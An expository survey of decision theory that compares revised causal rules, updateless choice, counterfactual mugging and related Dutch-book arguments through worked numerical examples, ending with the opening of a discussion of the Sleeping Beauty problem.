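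## Revised causal rules and how they fare

Other revisions of CDT change the credences an agent uses to compare her acts, or the time from which she compares them, but not her attitude to risk. Most keep the principle of causal dominance, by which she prefers one act to another if it does better in every state that she can't influence. This principle implies that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

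### Ratifiability

An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expectation once the agent is certain that she will perform it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring EDT into line with CDT, and some causal decision theorists have since revised their own theory to require that agents choose only ratifiable acts. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

The requirement doesn't help with the Adversarial Offer, in which each $1 box holds $3 if a seller who is right 75 per cent of the time didn't expect the buyer to take it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that none of her three options is ratifiable. To put numbers on this, suppose that when the seller is wrong, he is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options. The causal expectations in dollars are then:

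| She is certain that she will | Buying box 1 | Buying box 2 | Buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 0 |
| Buy box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy nothing | 1.625 | 1.625 | 0 |

Whichever option she is certain she will choose, another looks better. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts therefore permits none of her options, including keeping her dollar.

A defender of the requirement could reply that tossing an unpredictable coin to choose a box is ratifiable. But suppose the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever he predicts a toss. If the buyer is certain she will toss, she prefers to keep her dollar, and if she is certain she will keep it, she prefers to buy, so again no option is ratifiable. The defender could insist that the buyer can also hide whether she will toss, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems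 can arise.

### Deliberating until credences settle

An agent with no ratifiable act may still reach a stable state of mind. Skyrms developed this idea in 1990, and Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have defended versions of it. As Fusco explains the procedure, the agent first works out the value of the status quo, which is the average of her acts' causal expectations weighted by her act credences:

V = Σ P(a) × E(U | do a), summed over all acts a.

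She then raises her credence in acts worth more than V and lowers it in acts worth less. This changes her opinion of what a predictor foresaw, since her new credence in each state s is the sum of P(s | a) over all acts a, weighted by her new act credences. She recalculates the causal expectations and repeats the steps until nothing changes.

In Death in Damascus, suppose that survival is worth 10 and that the agent begins with credence 0.6 that she will go to Damascus and find Death there. Going to Damascus is then worth 4 to her and going to Aleppo is worth 6, while V is 4.8. She therefore becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo, until the two cities are worth the same to her. On Joyce's view, she may then go to either.

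The same procedure leads her to buy a box in the Adversarial Offer. Let x be her credence that she will buy box 1 and 1 − x her credence that she will buy box 2, and suppose that when the seller is wrong, he expected the other box. The causal expectation is then 1.25 − 1.5x for box 1 and 1.5x − 0.25 for box 2. These are equal at x = 0.5, where each box is worth $0.50, so she prefers buying either box to keeping her dollar. If the seller can foresee three times in four which box she will end up buying, she still loses $0.25 on average. An extra cent in box 1 would only move the tie to x = 0.503.

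In some problems, the state a deliberator settles in depends on where she starts. Fusco imagines a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a reliable predictor who has left her $10 there if he expected her to stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if he expected her to take the free bus. She begins with credence 0.75 that she will stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so she becomes more confident of staying until she is certain of it and expects $10. She would expect $15 if she were certain of going, but to get there in small steps she would have to pass through states that look worse than her present one, with V falling from about $6.56 to $6 before rising. Skyrms's procedure doesn't allow this, and Fusco prefers a version that does.

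### Psycho Insurance

In Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, an agent who settles in the wrong state loses money for certain. In Schwarz's description of the case, the agent may press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw that she would press it, and gains her $1 if he foresaw that she would not. Afterwards, but before she learns the result, she may bet that he was right. The bet wins her $0.50 if he was and costs her $1.50 if he wasn't, so she should take it if she is more than 75 per cent confident that he was right, which she is.

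| | He foresaw pressing | He foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, then don't bet | 0 | 0 |

If she presses and he was right, she loses $1 on the button and wins $0.50 on the bet. If she presses and he was wrong, she gains $1 and loses $1.50. Either way she loses $0.50 overall, which she could have avoided by neither pressing nor betting.

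Let q be her credence that he foresaw pressing. She knows that she will take the bet, so pressing has a causal expectation of −0.50 and not pressing has one of

−1.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 2q.

Pressing is better whenever q is more than 0.5. Ahmed concludes that CDT requires an agent with such a credence to press, and he calls the result a diachronic Dutch book.

Schwarz replies that q can't be held fixed while she deliberates. Because she trusts the predictor, her credence that he foresaw pressing follows her credence that she will press. Schwarz assumes that the predictor can foresee what she will do even if she never makes up her mind, and finds three apparent equilibria:

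- She is certain that she will press, and expects −$0.50. Not pressing looks worse, at −$1.50.
- She is certain that she won't press, and expects $0.50. Pressing looks worse, at −$0.50.
- She is evenly undecided, and expects $0. She will end up with either −$0.50 or $0.50, because the predictor will have foreseen whichever act she performs. Choosing either act outright looks worse, since each has a causal expectation of −$0.50.

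Schwarz's preferred rule, best-equilibrium CDT, is to adopt the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. The agent should therefore leave the button alone and take the bet. She may begin with q at 0.7, but once she sees that not pressing is right, q should fall to nearly 0. She therefore never reaches the choice with the credence Ahmed's argument requires.

She escapes only because she may pass over the equilibrium nearest to her starting point. If she starts at q = 0.7 and adjusts her credences in small steps, as in Skyrms's procedure, pressing is initially worth −$0.50 and not pressing −$0.90. She becomes more confident that she will press, which makes not pressing look even worse, until she is certain that she will press and is sure to lose. If she starts at 0.3, she ends up certain that she will not press.

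Permissive CDT, which allows the agent to act on any equilibrium, also seems to let her press, but Schwarz isn't sure that it does, because pressing may not be an equilibrium. The −$1.50 figure for not pressing depends on her still betting on the predictor. But if she is certain that he predicted pressing, she may think that by not pressing she would learn he was wrong, and so would refuse the bet. Not pressing would then bring her $0, which is better than the −$0.50 from pressing, so certainty of pressing would not be stable.

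Whether this works depends on what she would believe if she did something she is certain she won't do. Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who is sure that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz thinks it is defensible, but not obvious, that if the two-boxer had taken only the opaque box, he would still have believed it was empty rather than expected a million. Even if that is right, a permissive agent might stay undecided and then happen to press. She would lose $0.50, although a bookie couldn't count on it.

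Best-equilibrium CDT has a drawback of its own, as the table shows. The agent doesn't press and then bets, but pressing and not betting would have left her $0.50 better off whatever the predictor foresaw. Schwarz examines Newcomb Insurance, a similar case that is also Ahmed's, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. After choosing, she must bet either that he predicted correctly, to win $25 or lose $75, or that he didn't, to win $75 or lose $25. In the best equilibrium she takes the opaque box alone, bets that he was correct and expects $125. Taking both boxes and betting against him would have left her with $50 more whether the opaque box was full or empty.

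Schwarz answers that the agent never controls both choices at once. If she is confident that the opaque box is full, she expects that changing only her choice of boxes would leave her with $25, and that changing only her bet would leave her with $75. This is a fair reply, and an agent who expects to go home with $125 is not obviously being exploited. But accepting it commits the causal decision theorist to applying dominance to single acts and not to sequences, even when the agent's desires stay the same and she learns nothing surprising in between.

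### Committing to a policy

The sure loss in the opt-out version of the Adversarial Offer arises because the buyer disagrees on Monday with the choice she will make on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a rule called policy-CDT, under which she follows on Tuesday the plan that CDT would have recommended committing to on Monday, even though she couldn't commit. Her four possible policies are to pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer, or to refuse and then buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Refusing and buying nothing is $0.20 better than paying, whatever the boxes hold, so she never pays.

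However, she still buys a box. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, so she can no more influence the boxes on Monday than on Tuesday, and by her causal expectations at least one of them is worth buying. Policy-CDT therefore has her refuse to pay and then buy a box, which avoids a sure loss of $0.20 but takes on an expected loss of $0.25. When the seller makes only one offer, a policy is just an act, and she loses the same $0.25 on average as any other causal buyer.

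Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that policy-CDT can make an agent's choice depend on something trivial. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem, with boxes the predictor filled according to the scan. If policy-CDT means following the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box, because CDT favours committing to one box before the scan. If she had not faced the peppermint decision, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes.

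It is also unclear whose earlier decisions count. Suppose the buyer's wife answers the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same theory. If they follow ordinary CDT, she pays $0.20 to keep her husband from buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend to the couple, since neither spouse makes both decisions. One could avoid these problems by always judging policies from some fixed early standpoint, as in updateless choice, but an agent who did so would take one box whenever the predictor examined her after that point.

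### Imprecise credences

The argument that a causal buyer must want one of the boxes assumes that she has a single credence in each of the seller's predictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she might instead have a set of credence functions, some on which box 1 is probably empty and others on which box 2 is. She could then value each act by the function least favourable to it and choose the act with the highest value. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this criterion, known as maxmin, its standard form in 1989.

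Suppose her credence that box 1 is full ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and box 2 is full whenever box 1 is empty. The worst value of buying either box is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so she keeps her dollar. She also has no reason to pay on Monday to avoid an offer that she will refuse on Tuesday. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If her credence that the opaque box is full ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, the worst value is $10,000 for taking it alone and $11,000 for taking both. Adding $1,000 to an act's value under every probability function adds $1,000 to its worst value, so the rule respects causal dominance.

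The seller can't overcome this by raising the prize, as he can with Solomon's risk-averse buyer. She buys only if a quarter of the prize is more than $1, and a seller who is right 75 per cent of the time would then lose money on average. But this holds only because her range of credences extends down to 0.25, the probability she would give to a box being full after buying it. If her lowest credence were 0.4, she would value a box at 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 and buy it. So the rule protects her only if her set of credences includes the pessimistic figure that EDT would have used, and a causal decision theorist needs some other reason for including it.

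The rule can make her miss out on money even when nobody is trying to predict her choice. Suppose a stranger has put $3 in one of two boxes by a method she knows nothing about, and sells the boxes for $1 each. If she may buy only one, she refuses, though an agent with precise credences would always think at least one box worth buying. If he offers them one after the other and she considers each offer separately, she refuses both and misses a certain gain of $1. Seamus Bradley, whose work Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, denies that an agent with imprecise credences must accept one of every such pair of bets. Someone who agrees with him can keep two-boxing and still refuse to buy from the seller, which neither equilibrium rules nor policy-CDT achieve.

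### Making the two expectations agree

Demski requires the two expectations to agree for any act the agent might perform, which departs further from CDT. An agent who thinks she might buy a box in the Adversarial Offer must value buying it at −$0.25, so she refuses.

Demski argues that a causal agent who understands her situation will often meet this requirement anyway. The argument, which first appeared in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, uses Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. A node D stands for the agent's decision, which sets a probability for each act, and a node A for the act she performs. There are four conditions:

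1. A single net describes the problem, and its arrows fit its probabilities. CDT uses the arrows, and EDT uses only the probabilities.
2. Every act has at least some minimum probability above zero.
3. The agent knows D, and D is still a decision she would make given that knowledge.
4. Nothing except D directly influences A.

Given these conditions, the two expectations must match. By the fourth, any correlation between her act and something that isn't an effect of it must run through D. By the third, she already knows D, so her act tells her nothing more about such things. The only correlations left are with the effects of her act, which CDT counts too. P(s | a) therefore equals P(s | do a) for every state s, and the second condition ensures that P(s | a) is defined. (Taking limits can replace the second condition, but the result then depends on how the limits are taken.)

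The fourth condition is the weakest, as Demski accepts, since the robot's cosmic ray influences A without going through D. He thinks the arrows in such examples usually point the wrong way. If an agent experimented with different acts and something kept changing along with them, she would come to regard it as an effect of her act, not a cause. A reader objected with the case of two distant copies of a deterministic program that receive the same information. Their acts are perfectly correlated, but they can't each be an effect of the other, because a Bayes net contains no loops. Demski replied that each copy should regard itself as controlling the other logically, if not physically. Each copy would then need its own net, and there would be no single account of what causes what.

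The case for two-boxing depends on how much the predictor knows. Suppose an agent decides to let a random process choose for her, with probability 0.99 of taking both boxes and 0.01 of taking only the opaque one. If the predictor can read her decision but can't foresee the outcome of the random process, she learns nothing new about the opaque box from her act. With credence 0.01 that it is full, the causal and evidential expected values are both 10,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both.

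If the predictor can also foresee the random process, his prediction is correlated with her act even when she knows her decision. The fourth condition then holds only if the prediction is an effect of the act, although he made it the day before. Demski is willing to count it as an effect. The causal expectation of taking one box then rises to match the conditional expectation, and she takes one box. On this account, she influences whatever her act is still evidence of once she knows her decision, which causal decision theorists deny.

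Demski has another argument for requiring causal and conditional expectations to match, from research on whether an agent would want a successor to choose as it does. A theorem by Sam Eisenstat assumes that the agent's expectation for the act it selects equals its expectation before it knows which act that will be. An agent that could always predict its own acts would satisfy this assumption, but some situations make this impossible. For example, someone might pay the agent less the more confidently it had expected the act it performs. Matching causal and conditional expectations satisfies the assumption without such foresight. Demski grants that the match is sufficient but not necessary, since the differences between the two expectations might cancel out across acts.

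The requirement is easier to defend for acts that the agent might well perform. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) applies it in this limited form to a learning program that chooses among models of how the world responds to its acts. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, the program sometimes used a model in which its opponent's move didn't depend on its own. Going straight then looked best, and because the opponent was an identical program, the two crashed. The remedy is to reject a model if the gap between its causal and conditional estimates, multiplied by the probability that the program will use that model, stays large. The gap is weighted by probability because conditional estimates about rare choices are unreliable. A rich trader could bet that a choice would turn out badly and so lead the program to avoid it, which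 would void the bets and leave the trader with nothing to pay. The sure loss in the two-stage Dutch book contains the same kind of product, P(a) × |c − e|.

An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes escapes the requirement in Newcomb's problem, just as she escapes the two-stage book. Certainty doesn't give her the same way out in the Adversarial Offer. If she is certain that she won't buy a box, she can use her ordinary causal expectations, which imply that both boxes are probably full and worth buying. But as soon as she thinks she might buy one, the requirement applies again and buying is worth −$0.25. She can settle on refusing only if she also values buying at −$0.25 when she is certain that she won't buy.

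## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

An agent who chooses updatelessly follows the policy that was best by her prior credences, even after new evidence arrives. Policy-CDT was similar, but it judged policies from the standpoint of the agent's first decision. In most problems, an updateless agent makes the same choice she would have made after updating her credences. When the choices differ, defenders of updateless choice argue that an agent who updates undermines a plan she had good reason to make.

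### When planning ahead makes no difference

Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives usually leads to the same act as choosing afterward. Demski explains this agreement in a decision-tree argument for EDT, where an act's value in advance is its later value times the probability of reaching the choice. Suppose an infection test has a 0.5 probability of coming back positive, and after a positive result treatment would be worth 8 to the agent and waiting 5. In advance, a plan to treat adds 4 to her expected utility and a plan to wait adds 2.5, so treatment ranks higher both before and after the result.

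More generally, let a policy π assign an act π(e) to each piece of evidence e that she might receive. Its expected value in advance is

V(π) = Σ P(e) × E(U | e and π(e)), summed over all e.

Each term contains only one of the planned acts, so she can find the best policy by finding the best act for each piece of evidence separately. She does the same if she waits, conditionalizes and follows EDT.

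This works only if payoffs depend on the acts she actually performs. What she plans to do after one piece of evidence must not affect which evidence she receives or her payoff after receiving a different piece.

The argument also compares policies that differ in one choice at a time, which isn't always enough when there are infinitely many choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. In advance she would want to change infinitely many of these choices together, but not any one of them alone.

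### Counterfactual mugging

No infinity is needed if a predictor can reward an agent for what she would have done. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest and perfectly reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid him on tails. She first hears of the arrangement when he tells her the coin has landed tails.

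| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After tails, paying costs her $100 and is neither a cause nor evidence of anything good, so she refuses whether she follows CDT or EDT. An updateless agent pays. The act planned for tails determines the payoff on heads, so the formula for V(π) no longer splits into separate choices.

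If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 unless she paid. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of it too late, so the question is whether she should still pay, as she would have committed to do.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates the other condition, because the agent's policy affects what she is likely to see. The second box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box if he foresees that she would take it alone on seeing it full, and he is right 99 per cent of the time. If her policy is to take only the first box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, her expected payoff in advance is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. If her policy is always to take both, it is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. Yet once she sees the million, taking both boxes brings $1,000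 more, and both CDT and EDT favour it.

Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 behind when everything is in plain view. Schwarz lists this among the cases where functional decision theory, a related rule proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives "insane recommendations". People may find updateless choice more intuitive when the predictor makes threats. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost him and his victim $150 million each unless she pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that she will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs her less than refusing, so a victim who decides based on her current situation pays. If her policy is to refuse, he doesn't release the virus.

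### Can a bookie exploit someone who refuses?

An agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging does not face a sure loss. She neither gains nor loses, whichever way the coin lands, and gives up only an expected gain. She isn't certain to do worse than someone who pays, since on tails she is $100 better off.

A bookie might try to exploit her change of mind to cause her a sure loss. Before the toss, he sells her a commitment to pay on tails, for a fee f. If the coin lands tails, he lets her cancel the commitment for a charge g of less than $100. The commitment seems to be worth $4,950 when she buys it, and on tails cancelling costs less than paying. Suppose f is $10, g is $50, and the predictor bases his decision on what she would finally do. The predictor foresees that she would cancel, so he gives her nothing on heads.

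| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, bought for $10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Cancellation | not needed | −$50 |
| Dealings with the predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −$10 | −$60 |

In general she loses f on heads and f + g on tails. But she buys the commitment only if she fails to foresee that she will cancel it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and knows that the predictor does too, so she values the deal at −10 − 0.5 × 50 = −$35. If the predictor instead relied on the signed commitment, she would be right to buy and cancel. She would gain $9,990 on heads and lose $60 on tails, so this isn't a Dutch book either.

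Making the bookie persistent doesn't help him. Persistence worked in Lewis's case because the agent was going to make a bad trade on Tuesday whatever she did on Monday. Here she has a commitment to cancel only if she bought it, so the bookie can't exploit her if she turns it down. He also can't turn her refusal into a sure loss by adding fair bets on the coin. Her expected gain from refusing is zero, and fair bets leave it at zero, while a sure loss would make it negative.

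She will, however, pay for a commitment she can't cancel. If it costs $1,000, she ends up with $9,000 on heads and −$1,100 on tails. Someone who paid the predictor on tails without a commitment would be $1,000 better off either way. The buyer who paid to cancel the Adversarial Offer also spent money to stop herself making a choice she could have avoided for free. But that buyer was certain to lose money overall, while this agent still expects to gain $3,950.

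The following variation, which is original, does produce a sure loss. Suppose that on heads the predictor pays no reward, but fines the agent $10,000 if she would have refused on tails. She knows she would refuse, so she expects to lose $5,000 and buys the binding commitment for $1,000. She then loses $1,000 on heads or $1,100 on tails. Foreseeing her refusal doesn't protect her, because that is why she buys the commitment. An agent who would pay on tails without the commitment would lose nothing on heads and $100 on tails.

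This still isn't an ordinary Dutch book, because the agent never agreed to risk the fine. A homeowner who insures against fire is also certain to lose the premium, and nobody thinks her irrational. Unlike the homeowner, though, the agent could remove the risk for free if she could count on herself to pay. A defender of updating can reply, as Levi does, that the agent takes the best option she has at each point.

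The coherence argument for updateless choice is weaker than the Dutch books it resembles. It shows that an updating agent may disagree in advance with her own later choice, and would pay to prevent it, even though her desires stay the same and she learns only something she knew she might learn. To conclude that she is irrational, we need the further premise that a rational agent's plans and later choices never conflict in this way.

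### A case with a worse result either way

A symmetrical version of the problem comes closer to a proof. The predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 either way. He then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
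| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

If she takes as given what she would do had the coin landed the other way, refusing always saves her $100. She then refuses on both heads and tails and gets nothing, though always paying would have brought her $9,900 however the coin landed. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the payment with a button. Someone who doesn't care about the other outcome of the toss would press it on both heads and tails, and would be worse off either way.

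An agent can pay here without caring about what would have happened if the coin had landed differently. If she expects to reason the same way on heads and tails, paying is evidence that she would have paid on the other side, and so that she is about to receive $10,000. An updating agent who follows EDT therefore pays, because she expects to end up with more money if she does. In Nesov's problem, paying is not evidence that she will receive anything.

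One proposed fix is to charge $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that what she does in one case doesn't automatically determine what she does in the other. This weakens the evidence but probably doesn't remove it, since a person who would pay $100 for a chance of $10,000 would probably pay $200. The example is therefore a bigger problem for causal agents than for evidential ones.

### How this fits with conditionalization

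Lewis's Dutch book argument for following the evidence and the similar argument for setting it aside both compare plans by their expected value before the evidence arrives. By that standard, Lewis's agent had a bad plan.

Lewis's bets paid out on the infection and the test result, so the agent's plan for a positive result affected only what happened after a positive result. When the plan for each result affects only what happens after that result, the formula for V(π) splits into separate choices, and the best policy is to conditionalize and choose by the updated probabilities. Skyrms's converse result also needs this condition, which counterfactual mugging violates.

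An updateless agent can still change her credences. After tails, she is certain that the coin landed tails, so she should buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails if someone offers it for $0.60. Before the toss, the policy of buying this ticket only after tails is worth 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.20. Lewis's bookie can't make money from her, because her prices for ordinary bets match her conditional credences. She acts differently from the updating agent only when the predictor asks for his $100.

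Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who chooses among policies can always choose to act on all her evidence, which is usually the best policy. When another policy is better, an agent who must act on all her evidence can't always follow it.

### Plans, binding and initial credences

Philosophers had proposed related rules before Nesov's example. In the 1990s David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent may carry out a plan she had good reason to adopt, even when a different act looks better at the time. Meacham reads their theories as forbidding Eve to take every piece of apple if she has already planned to stop. The theories are less useful to someone who hears of Nesov's coin only after it has landed, since she had no plan to carry out.

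Meacham proposes a rule that needs no earlier plan, and no special willpower. Cohesive decision theory recommends whatever act belongs to the strategy with the highest expected value by the agent's initial credences. In its evidential version, the value of a strategy CS is

Σ ic(w | CS) × iu(w), summed over all possibilities w,

where ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities. The agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, whether or not she ever thought about it. Schwarz places this theory in one family with functional decision theory and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. In each, roughly, an agent should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose.

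A defender of the usual theories might say that these cases show only that being able to bind oneself is useful. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne take this view of Eve, who could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options. A theory's good advice to agents who can bind themselves doesn't excuse its bad advice to those who can't, just as good advice to omniscient people wouldn't excuse bad advice to ignorant ones.

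A critic might ask why anyone should defer to credences she has outgrown. Meacham replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove. The cohesive act may look unreasonable if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by one's current credences, but that standard is what the two sides dispute. He thinks the theory should be judged by whether its advice in particular cases seems right. This reply clears the theory of inconsistency, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the advice to pay $100 for nothing is plainly wrong.

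The theory also needs an account of which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones the agent happened to have. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those of an ideal person in her situation. The choice can change the verdict. If her initial credences already make her certain that the coin lands tails, the policy of paying is worth −$100 from the beginning. Meacham similarly points out that if an agent's initial credences already make her certain what the transparent boxes hold, she never expected to get rich by taking only one.

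### Does the average beg the question?

Defenders of paying often say that payers do better on average. A critic can answer that this average includes the $10,000 payers receive on heads, and that the dispute is over whether this money should matter to someone who knows the coin landed tails.

One response is that people can choose a policy before they meet the predictor. Someone who does so today can expect a policy of paying to earn her an average of $4,950 per encounter. An agent who starts out judging by her current expectations therefore has reason to become updateless from now on. But this reasoning covers only coins that she doesn't yet know about, so it gives her no reason to pay if she first considers the question after the predictor has arrived.

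Another response is that she might be part of the prediction. If the predictor works by simulating her, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, and if she is, paying could bring the real agent $10,000. If she cares about the real agent's money, a 1 per cent credence in being simulated is enough to make paying worthwhile, because 0.01 × $10,000 is slightly more than 0.99 × $100. This is an ordinary updating argument, though, and it fails if the predictor can foresee her choice without creating anything that could be unsure whether it is a simulation.

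A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar case. A lottery has two tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel they owed Bob the $100, although they gained nothing. Other readers pointed out that they may be thinking of their friendship with Bob and the favours he might do them in future. Nesov, by contrast, stipulates that the agent will never see the predictor again.

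The demand to pay looks harder to accept if the predictor uses a calculation instead of a coin. Suppose it asks the agent for $100 if a distant digit of pi is odd, and rewards her if the digit is even and she would have paid when asked. Before working out the digit, she may give each result credence 0.5. Once she learns that it is odd, she knows that the case in which she would have been rewarded is mathematically impossible. Even writers sympathetic to paying allow that she may refuse if the predictor uses a digit she has always known. They then have to say how much of her knowledge belongs in the prior.

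### Priors that prevent learning

An updateless agent may also keep giving weight to possibilities that her evidence has ruled out. In another comment on Nesov's post, a reader introduced a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Let p be the prior probability that she will meet No-mega and not the original predictor. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.331. Another reader put the limit at 9/29, or 0.310, by treating the $100 payment as $1,000. If p is 0.4, an updateless agent refuses to pay the first predictor even when he is standing in front of her and she knows that No-mega will never appear.

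Demski uses a similar example to argue that updateless choice conflicts with learning. An updateless agent begins with credence 0.5 that she will live on Earth and 0.5 that she will live in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated credences. If the reward is large enough, she refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth, however certain she becomes that she lives there. Learning from experience seems to require a broad prior, but a broad prior will include many worlds like Lizard World. An updateless agent who has one may therefore spend her life acting for the sake of worlds she has strong evidence against.

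Critics reply that an ordinary agent can have a foolish prior too. She might think that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples, and nothing she experienced while alive would refute this. Demski accepts this but thinks that updateless agents have a worse problem, because worlds that their evidence does refute still influence their choices. Another reply is that for every world that rewards some act, there may be another that punishes it. Demski doubts that all these rewards and punishments would cancel out.

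Updateless agents can still learn in simpler cases. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that rainbows are valuable and 0.5 to the hypothesis that puppies are, and will find out which is true before it decides what to make. If rainbows are valuable, it can produce 100 units of value by making them. If puppies are valuable, it can produce 90 by making puppies. The best policy in advance is to make whichever turns out to be valuable.

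| Policy | Value counts only in the actual world | Value counts in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever is not valuable | 0 | 95 |

The third column assumes what Demski calls "nosy neighbours". On the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are now valuable even in the world where the evidence favours puppies, and on the puppy hypothesis, puppies are valuable even in the world where it favours rainbows. The best policy is then to make rainbows whatever the evidence, so learning which hypothesis is true doesn't change what the agent does. Whether this is a fault depends on whether such hypotheses deserve any credence. Demski thinks many of them are nonsense, but also that an agent can't exclude all the nonsense from its prior without first learning something.

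### An open-minded version

Demski's remedy is to let the prior change slowly. At each time, the agent follows the policy that is best by the credences she had at some earlier time. That earlier time may lag far behind the present, but it moves forward without limit. She is an ordinary updating agent if there is no lag, and would be fully updateless if the earlier time never moved.

Suppose the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because the same coin toss landed tails, and would have brought $10,000 every week if it had landed heads. A fully updateless agent who can afford it pays forever. Demski's agent pays until her reference point passes the toss, and then stops. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, she can keep paying, because her reference point is always earlier than the latest toss. Demski offers this approach to show the conflict between updatelessness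 and learning, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

The obvious objection is that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss she would prefer never to stop paying, and would spend money to make sure of it. Demski answers that the agent's earlier preference has authority only if she trusts the prior behind it. If we built a machine to act on our own prior but couldn't say exactly what that prior was, we would want the machine to correct its first guess as it learned more about us. Demski thinks we are in the same position towards ourselves. Open-minded updatelessness as first proposed was a narrower idea, in which an agent revises her prior when she thinks of a new possibility or reflects on how priors should be set.

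Critics also doubt that any general rule can separate the changes an agent should accept from those a predictor could exploit. Updating means giving up what she could have gained by holding firm, but holding firm may leave her stuck with a mistake. Demski replies that she can do some of each, and gives the example of a bargain between the two outcomes of the toss. She has $500, the predictor will come five times about the same coin, and she maximizes the product of what she would end up with on tails and on heads. John Nash's theory of bargaining would divide the gains in the same way between two people who would otherwise have nothing.

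| Times she pays | Final money on tails | Final money on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 0 | $50,500 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits that the bargain is artificial, since the agent on tails only loses by it and would need to gain elsewhere in a larger agreement. The bargain is also worse than paying all five times by the standard that made paying attractive. Before the toss, paying twice leaves her with an expected $10,400, while paying all five times would leave her with an expected $25,250.

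## Sleeping Beauty and repeated bets

A plan can also matter when nobody predicts the agent, if she may face the same choice more than once without knowing whether she has faced it before. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday's waking. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. What should her credence in heads be then?

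Halfers, including David Lewis (2001), answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about it by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, following Adam Elga, who argued in 2000 that the three possible wakings deserve equal credence. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day.

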